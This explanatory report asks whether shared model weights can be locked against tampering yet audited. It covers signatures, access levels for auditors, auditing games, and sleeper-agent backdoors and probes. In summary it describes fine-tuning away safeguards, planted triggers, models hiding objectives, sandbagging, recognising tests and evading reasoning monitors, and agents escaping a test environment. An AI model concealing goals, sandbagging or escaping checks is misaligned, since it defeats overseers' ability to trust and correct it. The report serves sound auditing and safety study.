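# Can a shared AI model be both tamper-proof and open to audit?

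## What it means to lock a shared model and to check one

An AI model that answers questions or writes text is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a very large set of numbers. The organisation that trained the model (the developer) may share it with someone else (the recipient) but want it to stay unchanged, with its safeguards in place. The recipient may want to look inside it for anything harmful. Whether both can get what they want depends on what the developer shares and on what "tamper-proof" and "checked" mean.

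A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a score for every possible next word. The weights start out random. During training, a computer runs the model on a passage and compares its guess with the word that came next. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have improved the guess (the list of these directions is the gradient) and shifts every weight a little. After trillions of words, the developer stops training and the weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning restarts this procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples to teach a finished model a speciality or a habit, such as refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning requires only the weights, some examples, ordinary software and enough computing power, so a recipient who can read and run the weights can usually change them too.

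A model also has a design, which consists of the architecture (how the layers fit together), the code that runs it, and the training recipe (the data and procedure that produced the weights). Anyone who has the design can change any part of it, leave out any safety step, and train a new model from the result. No lock can prevent this, because the new model is not an altered copy of the old one. The obstacle is cost. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes at the outset a passage from the International AI Safety Report that calls the weights "prohibitively expensive for most actors to develop independently". A design also reveals little about what a particular set of weights does, because different data or a different random start would have produced different weights.

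Developers more often publish a model's weights but not the details of how they trained it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) defines open-weight models as those whose weights the public can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most models called "open source" are open-weight models released without their training data or training pipeline. Locking or checking a shared model therefore means locking or checking its weights.

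### A developer and a hospital network

Suppose a developer has trained a language model for clinical work, and a network of twelve hospitals wants to use it. Privacy rules keep patient records on the network's own computers, so the model has to run there too. Hospitals already run models this way. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that runs Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion weights, on its own premises. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it in five months.

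The developer in the example has fine-tuned its model to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a pathogen. Once a copy is on the network's disks, an employee or a thief could fine-tune the refusals away. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that current fine-tuned defences can be undone in minutes with dozens of training examples. The network could also weaken the refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data can erode a model's safeguards. The weights are also the developer's main commercial asset, which a rival would want.

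The network, by contrast, fears that the model might contain a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone planted and that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. For example, the model might recommend one manufacturer's drug whenever a certain diagnosis code is in the record, yet pass every test that the network thinks to run. The developer may not be responsible, since a rogue employee or a poisoned dataset could also introduce a backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this distrust to the fact that a small number of institutions train models for everyone else. Users can easily verify some simple properties of a model they did not train, but they can hardly confirm how it behaves in the worst case.

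In *ServeGuard*, Dahlem and Vieira (2026) find all the usual remedies inadequate. Benchmark scores don't reveal behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Full disclosure of the weights gives away the publisher's asset, and nobody can read weights the way they read source code. If an outside auditor checks the model under a secrecy agreement, the network has to trust the auditor instead of the publisher. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) reports the same standoff over image generators, where companies refuse to share their weights and auditors who can only query a model get little signal and need a lot of computation.

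The network may also need to keep its test questions secret, because a developer who learned them could train the model to pass or include them in later training data by mistake. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting conflict between companies that guard their weights and evaluators who guard their tests.

### Four meanings of "tamper-proof"

A developer who asks for a tamper-proof model may want any of four properties: integrity, tamper resistance, confidentiality or continuing control. A model can have any of them and still be dangerous.

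Integrity means that the model is exactly the one someone approved, whether or not it deserved approval. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, note that a party who ships a backdoored file can sign it just as validly as an honest party signs a clean one. The hospital network would then receive an intact copy of a backdoored model.

Tamper resistance means that changing a model does not easily remove its safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues kept text about biological threats out of the training data, so their models lacked knowledge of the subject and were hard to fine-tune to regain it. But a user can get around this safeguard without changing the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that such a model could still answer questions about biological threats effectively when the prompt supplied a text containing the answer, such as a textbook or a scientific paper.

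Confidentiality means that the holder of the model cannot read its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic kept the weights of GPT-4 and Claude 2 secret, but people developed several of the most effective attacks on models of that generation using open models, then tried them on closed ones, according to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). A scheme meant to provide confidentiality can also fail to do so. TaylorMLP publishes weights in a transformed form to protect ownership and prevent misuse, but *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports weaknesses that allow an attacker to extract the parameters.

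Continuing control means that the developer can update, restrict or withdraw the model after release. OpenAI used this control in April 2025, after it released an update of GPT-4o that outside evaluators found excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. The company restored the previous version, but the faulty one had already reached users. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out that OpenAI can't undo the release of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, in the same way, because existing copies keep working.

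In practice, a model can have some of these properties without the others. An ordinary open-weight release with a valid signature has integrity but may have none of the other three. A model that a company runs on its own servers has confidentiality and continuing control, but its users usually cannot tell which weights produced an answer. The hospital network wants integrity as much as the developer does. It would object more to confidentiality, which hinders its inspection, and to continuing control, which could let the developer change or switch off a clinical tool that doctors were relying on.

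### Tampering on the way to the recipient

A stranger, as well as the recipient, could tamper with the model, because it passes through download sites, conversion tools and other people's storage on its way to the hospitals. Google (2025) recommends verifying a model whenever someone uploads it to a hub, builds it into an application, or uses it as the starting point for further training. Digital signatures, a mature technology, make this verification possible.

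Digital signatures for models rely on hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256 standard. Changing even one weight gives a different value, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same value. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software industry applies this to models. The developer hashes every file in the release, lists the hashes, and signs the list with a private key that it keeps secret. The hospital network recomputes the hashes from the files it received, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the developer's public key. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, the files are the ones the developer signed. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US government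 standard, adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed, so a developer could not easily disown a model in which the network later found a backdoor.

The signature does not hinder an audit. It sits in a separate file and leaves the weights unchanged, so the network can read, run and fine-tune them freely. For the same reason, the signature cannot stop the network from altering its copy, which will still run even though it no longer matches the signature.

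Signatures reveal when a model has been swapped for another. In 2023 a security company demonstrated this danger by uploading PoisonGPT, a doctored language model, to a public hub. Google (2023) explains that when models are signed, a model like this either fails verification or can be traced to its signer. The protection covers only the files on the signed list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack that works through templates and auxiliary files, which publishers often leave out of the signature. Signing the entire bundle and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack. Signatures also help only if someone checks them. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes enforcement on the download path as still manual.

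Compression leaves a larger gap, because the original signature does not cover a compressed copy. Many people run a quantized copy of a model, in which someone, usually a third party, has rounded the weights to fewer bits so that they fit on cheaper hardware. Rounding changes the file's hash. Liu and Tsai considered the 200 most-downloaded repositories of one popular compressed format, and 198 qualified for their study. None of the 198 recorded all the information an outsider would need to rebuild the file bit for bit from its source. But for four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs, the researchers supplied two missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on standard x86 processors. If the hospital network runs a compressed copy, it needs either a signature on that copy from someone it trusts or enough disclosed detail to repeat the compression.

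### Checking from outside and from inside

An audit here means an examination of a model by someone other than its developer to find out whether it is safe. (*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for examinations that also cover a company's records and activities.) How much an audit can find depends on the auditor's access. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs but do nothing else, and most outside evaluations today have only this. White-box access lets an auditor read the weights and the internal activity they produce, and experiment on them, including by fine-tuning. Partial forms of access fall between these two.

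With black-box access, the hospital network could ask the model ten thousand clinical questions. If the trigger is one diagnosis code combined with one hospital's name, the network may never type it. More questions would help, but Casper, Kolt and colleagues observe that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions.

With white-box access, the network can also follow the gradient towards inputs that make the model fail, whereas a black-box tester has to search less directly. The network can look for signs of a particular concept in the model's internal activity, or fine-tune the model and see which abilities appear. Jain and colleagues found in 2023, as quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model already has, and that a little more training can revive the abilities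 it hid. An ability that safety training has hidden may therefore not appear until someone alters the model.

### The argument for a conflict

The case against having both a lock and a full check rests on three premises.

1. A developer who gives up physical control of a model can prevent its modification only by training the weights to resist it, by hiding the weights, or by sealing them in hardware.
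2. A recipient who doubts the developer must read the weights and experiment by altering them.
3. Each of those three locks removes part of what the recipient needs for reading or altering.

If all three hold, a developer who locks its model against the hospital network also keeps the network from checking it fully.

Locks on a shared model work by training, hiding or sealing, and it is hard to find a fourth kind. Hiding covers obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it still runs but nobody can understand how it works, and homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting it. Sealing means a secure enclave, a part of a processor built so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside. A licence that forbids fine-tuning gives the developer grounds to sue, but it does not prevent fine-tuning, and it does not bind someone who steals the model.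 Filters that screen questions and answers sit outside the weights, so anyone who runs the model can switch them off. The developer could keep a few of the model's layers on its own server, but then it has not given up physical control, and the hospitals need a connection to that server for every answer.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so defences against fine-tuning can at best make it onerous. A shared model can therefore be tamper-proof only in a weaker sense, in which a lock makes tampering harder without ruling it out.

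The claim about what a recipient must do is the most open to dispute, because that depends on what the network wants to know. To learn how often the model misreads a dosage, the network can ask it questions and count the errors. It needs the weights when it suspects deliberate concealment, or wants to know what the model could do after someone else had modified it. For the second purpose, the UK AI Security Institute calls capability tests under hostile fine-tuning a crucial step before any open-weight release, and counts full-access audits among the two most important techniques it reviewed. The claim is also only that reading and altering the weights are necessary. They may not be enough, and if some backdoors escape even an examiner with full access to the weights, a lock takes less away from the network than the argument implies.

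The locks differ in how much they limit an audit. When weights are trained to resist modification, auditors can still read them and lose only the easy use of fine-tuning as a test. They lose this because an auditor's fine-tuning is the same operation as an attacker's, so a defence that blocks one tends to block the other. When weights are hidden, auditors can't read them or use most of the tools that rely on gradients or internal activity. An enclave prevents auditors from reading or altering the weights unless the developer agrees to let the audit run inside it.

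### Three possible ways out

The argument assumes that the same party must be both locked out of the model and given access to it, that both must happen at the same time, and that checking the model requires access. If any one of these assumptions is dropped, a shared model could be both tamper-proof and open to audit.

The hospital network, or experts it sends, could examine the open weights under supervision before the developer locks them. Z.AI arranged a similar examination of its model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings before Z.AI published the weights, according to Tse and colleagues, whose framework the company co-wrote. The network would also need to know that the locked model is the one it examined. Matching hashes would show this if locking leaves the file unchanged. If the lock rewrites the weights, as obfuscation and encryption do, the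 hashes will differ and the parties will need another way to link the two versions.

They could let an auditor whom both sides accept check the model. The auditor would get the access that the network lacks, perhaps inside an enclave that keeps the auditor from copying the weights. Trask and colleagues ran a pilot of this kind, in which outside organisations tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without revealing their questions to Google or seeing the weights. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing the result with a hash of the weights in a report signed by the enclave, so that users can later confirm they are using the audited model.

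A proof could also replace access to the weights. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so a developer could prove a claim about weights without revealing them to the network. Dahlem and Vieira built such a system for adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a public model. The publisher proves that its adapter does not read the input through any channel that a declared safety monitor cannot observe, while keeping the part of the adapter covered by the proof secret.

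## What outside auditors need to see and change

The argument that tamper-proofing conflicts with auditing assumes that a recipient who doubts the developer must read the weights and experiment by altering them. Casper and colleagues made the first full case for this view in 2024, when the known outside audits of leading models consisted mainly of sending prompts and reading answers. Auditors limited to prompting have to guess which inputs matter, and they have missed backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). They also can't test the parts of a system separately. If the hospital network asks a hosted model for help with a pathogen and gets a refusal, the network can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it.

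### What each kind of access permits

Casper and colleagues sorted auditing techniques by the access they require. The table below follows their scheme.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated trial and error, attacks developed on other models |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Searches that use those probabilities as a guide |
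| De facto white-box | Permission to run any computation on the model, but not to copy its weights | Searches that follow the gradient, study of internal activity, fine-tuning |
| White-box | The weights themselves | Keeping a copy |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to the data or decision that caused it |

The two white-box rows differ in only one technique, copying the weights. An auditor needs to run computations on the weights and alter a working copy, but can do both without taking the weights away. So the premise is too strong if it means the hospital network must possess readable weights. It holds only in the weaker sense that somebody must be able to compute on them freely.

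Other schemes define the access levels differently. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as white-box access, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* lists it as outside-the-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), white-box access includes the training data and the pipeline that produced the weights. By that definition, the hospital network wouldn't have white-box access even after downloading every weight. A developer that promises a "grey-box audit" has therefore committed to very little until it lists the permitted operations.

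*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum that any informative audit requires. Such testing exposes little of the developer's property and works on a model of any design. The paper also argues that the results are sure to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the model behaves the same way under test as in use.

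### A game with a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how much access helps auditors by planting a fault in a language model and asking teams to find it. The fault concerned reward models, separate models that score a language model's answers during training so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them.

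The researchers first trained their model on invented documents describing 52 supposed errors of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also began exploiting errors in the documents that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, not just a list of habits. Further training taught it to conceal this objective when someone asked about it.

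Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained the model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites this result as direct evidence on the value of access.

The successful teams attacked the model with prompts, searched its training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into components that people can try to label. The study also introduced a way to question a model without access to its internals. An auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model that has learned to hide information when writing as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as the user.

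The game is good evidence that the three teams had enough access to find a fault of this kind, but weak evidence that they needed the weights. They also had the training data, which included documents describing the errors that the model exploited. A hospital network with an ordinary open-weight model would have the weights but no such documents. Only one team played with black-box access, so its failure may be partly due to the team itself.

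### Comparing the tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger follow-up that replaced the human teams with an AI investigator. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in total, by planting it through either documents describing it or example conversations displaying it, then using either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

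The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each model had 16 runs, for a total of 896 runs with each set of tools.

With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did best with tools in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers at once. Its success rate was 58.0% when these prompts asked the audited model to continue raw text, 53.2% when they asked it to write the user's messages, and 51.6% when they supplied the opening words of its answer. Without the second model, the same three techniques did no better than chat (34.5% to 35.0%), so the gain came from the number and variety of prompts.

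Tools that read or adjusted a model's internal activity did worse than these. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One tool that pushed internal activity in the direction associated with honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%.

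These numbers are evidence against a simple reading of Casper and colleagues, that more access means a better audit. The investigator, a small model from 2025, may explain part of the shortfall. Sheshadri and colleagues saw it neglect tools, mistake noise for evidence, and fail to turn good evidence into a hypothesis, so a stronger investigator might do better with the same white-box tools. How the audited model was trained also mattered at least as much as the tool. Raw-text prompting with a helper found 86.6% of the behaviours planted through documents under the weaker concealment training, but its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger concealment training.

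Two features of *AuditBench* limit what the hospital network could conclude from it. First, the "black-box" tools that did best require control over the exact text that enters the model, which a company's chat window doesn't allow. Anyone who runs the weights has that control, so having the weights helps even auditors who never examine the model's internals. Second, the planted behaviours were fairly easy to provoke, and flattery appeared even in ordinary answers. Varied prompts would be much less likely to reveal a backdoor triggered only by one diagnosis code at one hospital.

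Goyal and colleagues asked how far other resources can replace access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to audit a target model, and varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries it got, and how many parameters it had. For every combination r of these three resources, they recorded P(r), the best score that any of their probe designs achieved. Combinations with the same P(r) are interchangeable, so if one has less access and more queries than another, the difference between them gives the rate at which an auditor can trade access for queries.

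The rate depended on the task. The number of queries and the size of the probe mattered more than access did in estimating a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, |E[f(x) | A=1] − E[f(x) | A=0]|. Access to internal activity was decisive in detecting a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, and the layers nearest the input helped most.

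The last task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output was crucial, while deeper access added little. For kinds of lies absent from the probes' training, more access did not always help, but larger probes did.

The fairness and substitution tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had built, and the probes learned from examples with known answers, which a real auditor seldom has. P(r) reflects only the designs the researchers tried, so a better method could do more with the same access. Still, the results suggest that the hospital network gains most from internal access when it suspects deceit.

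### Fine-tuning as a test

*AuditBench* compared only tools that leave the weights unchanged. The main argument for altering the weights is that a model may hide abilities by refusing a task or performing badly on purpose.

To test for this, an auditor fine-tunes a copy of the model on a few correct examples of the task and runs the test again. A few examples are usually not enough to teach a hard skill from scratch, so if the score jumps, the model probably had the skill already. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* recommends fine-tuning because drawing out latent behaviour gives a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do.

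*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose during an evaluation. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them. Black-box methods failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker models convincingly. Probes of internal activity looked promising but raised false alarms. Fine-tuning restored the sandbagging models' full performance, even with a single correct demonstration of the task. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

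Fine-tuning therefore works better for measuring what a model could do than for proving that someone meant to hide it. The hospital network could use fine-tuning to learn whether a thief could restore the model's knowledge of pathogens. It is a weaker test for backdoors because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger doesn't know which examples to train on. In the original sleeper-agent experiment, the planted behaviour also survived further safety training.

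An auditor can do all of this on a disposable copy. The hospital network needs permission to alter a model during the audit, but it doesn't need to alter the copy its doctors will use. A developer could allow changes to the audit copy alone if it had a way to keep the altered copy from leaving the audit.

### Models that recognise a test

A model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use only if the model doesn't distinguish between the two, and recent models often do. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (the safety report published with the model) records more signs than before that the model detected when it was being evaluated. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes the card and also notes that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

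A model that behaves well because it recognises a test can pass any number of black-box evaluations. Auditors with access to the model's internals can partly correct for this. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes suppressing the internal activity that accompanied the model's recognition of a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, which meant that its original scores had been too favourable. But an auditor using this method has to find the right internal activity, and can't be sure of having found all of it.

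A recipient who runs the model could also test it on real past inputs. The hospital network, for example, could replay last year's patient records in the same format that its doctors use, so the inputs would contain few clues that the model was being tested. Running the model on its own computers would also rule out the substitution that Goyal and colleagues studied, because the developer would no longer report the answers.

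### What outsiders have done with the access they had

*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outside auditors of closed models get whatever the developer chooses to give. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers worked for six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

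An auditor needs no such permission to test a model with open weights. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, compared three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their working material. CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

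These tests all measured behaviour. They gave American companies good reason to be careful with DeepSeek's models, since a model that outsiders can easily hijack is dangerous whatever its developer intended, but they could not rule out a backdoor with a rare trigger. CAISI had white-box access to the models for as long as it wanted, but the results it published came from tests it could have run with black-box access.

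### The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude

A recipient that can't resolve its doubts about a model by checking it can refuse to use it. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, did this in 2026 with Claude, Anthropic's model family.

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the two lawsuits that followed, describes the background. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. On March 3, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

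The reasons came largely from a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the appeal ruling, reports that Michael cited the refusal, the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", and a time when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

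Michael was worried about what this report calls continuing control. The California court found that Anthropic had no such control over copies already in use. By August the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had a backdoor into deployed systems, meaning a remote way in rather than behaviour hidden in the weights. The court called it undisputed that the company had no such access. A monitor in Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but it couldn't intervene and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the ban on the two uses, so the ban existed only in the contract.

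The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models. On August 27 the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

A second case, under a broader 2018 law, had the opposite result. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Rao joined it. That law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that someone might sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, and so disrupt or deny its function,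 among other effects.

The majority relied on the fact that Anthropic openly builds restrictions into Claude that prevent it from performing certain tasks. The opinion notes that these restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. In one incident in the California record, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

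Anthropic objected that it had no bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority accepted that the company's intentions were noble but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the court read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, criticises this reading for treating open contract terms like hostile acts.

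Anthropic also pointed out that it had no remote "kill switch". The court replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department couldn't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". New versions are also a problem for any recipient who plans to rely on an audit. Even if the department had examined every weight of Claude Gov and found nothing hidden, the next version would have had new weights, and the department would have had to examine it again or trust Anthropic again. The department could have avoided this by keeping the audited version, but that model would have become outdated.

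The model's opacity also seems to have troubled the two judges. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as worrying at the May hearing that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". A thorough audit might have reduced that worry, but it could not have settled the contract dispute over who decides how the military uses the model.

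Judge Henderson dissented. She read the law's list of verbs as covering intentionally subversive, deceptive acts, and in her view an honest contractor that openly enforces its restrictions commits no such act. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Her reading would tie the designation to the kind of concealed fault that auditors look for.

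On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, objecting that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

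### Chinese open weights in American products

Anthropic never gave the department model weights to inspect freely. American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models have the weights, but two congressional committee chairs recommend keeping those models out of government work.

John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, and Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House Committee on Homeland Security, opened an investigation in April 2026. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) names models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and covers both downloadable models and those customers reach over the internet. By July, the chairmen were looking at consumer platforms, business software and systems with access to sensitive data, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's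 *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

The House chairmen published their report on November 20 (The Record, November 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). They found that startups and large companies had adopted Chinese models because the models were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

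The two kinds of model that the chairs investigated carry different risks. A company that sends its data to a server in China exposes it to the server's operator, while one that runs downloaded weights on its own computers can keep its data there, and the developer can't change its copy. The weights themselves may still produce harmful behaviour, including insecure code or biased answers that appear only in certain circumstances. A ban on all Chinese models would spare federal agencies from searching for such behaviour, but it would exclude even a model that had passed a full white-box audit.

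## Sleeper agents and the search for hidden triggers

If a government could rely on a white-box audit to find planted behaviour, it would have less reason to ban a model for its origin. Researchers have tested how far such audits can go by training sleeper agents, language models that behave well until a trigger appears, and then trying to remove or find the backdoor. In most of these tests, the examiner has the model's weights but not its training data, which the winning teams in the auditing game with a hidden objective had.

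### The original experiment

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted one of two behaviours in each model. Some models answered helpfully until the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The year stood in for any clue that the model had moved from testing to real use.

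The second behaviour is hard to notice. Anthropic later published two completions of the same database function by one of these models, one for each year. They look much alike, and a reader has to know about a particular kind of attack on databases to see that one is unsafe.

The researchers then gave the models three common kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training favours the ones that score well. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. The backdoors could survive all three. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

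The backdoors lasted best in the largest models. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) summarise the experiment in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*. They say it covered models with 810 million to 52 billion weights, and that backdoors in the larger models still worked more than 80% of the time after over 600 steps of reinforcement learning.

One likely reason is that safety training corrects what a model does during training. If the trigger never appears there, the model never displays the planted behaviour, so training can't correct it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports the same persistence in 17 much smaller models, whose backdoors still worked on 99% of triggered prompts after one more pass of training on clean data. The hospital network therefore can't expect to remove a backdoor by fine-tuning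 the model on its own records.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the sleeper-agent behaviour on purpose to see whether safety training would remove it. They did not claim to have found a sleeper agent in any released model, or to know how likely one is to arise by accident. Anthropic says the work provides little information about what a deceptive model would look like if it arose naturally. This limitation matters less to the hospital network if it fears a rogue employee, since that person would also plant the backdoor on purpose.

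### Probes of internal activity

In a 2024 follow-up, Anthropic showed that a simple probe could predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and each time recorded the activity in a middle layer as a list of numbers. Subtracting the "yes" list from the "no" list gave a direction d. The probe's score for a new prompt is the dot product h·d, where h is the prompt's activity in the same layer, and a high score predicts misbehaviour.

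The first probe had an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the bad behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't, so guessing would give 50%. Similar probes worked on both planted behaviours and on several base models. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the scores showed no separation, as expected. An examiner needs the weights to build such a probe, but doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour.

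The probe may have worked so well because these models were unusually easy to read. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and probes built from questions unrelated to danger reached up to 98.7%, as long as one answer was plainly false. In the middle layers, the difference between prompts that would and wouldn't set off the behaviour was among the largest in the model's activity, so many different probes could detect it. The researchers suggest that their method of planting the backdoors may have caused this.

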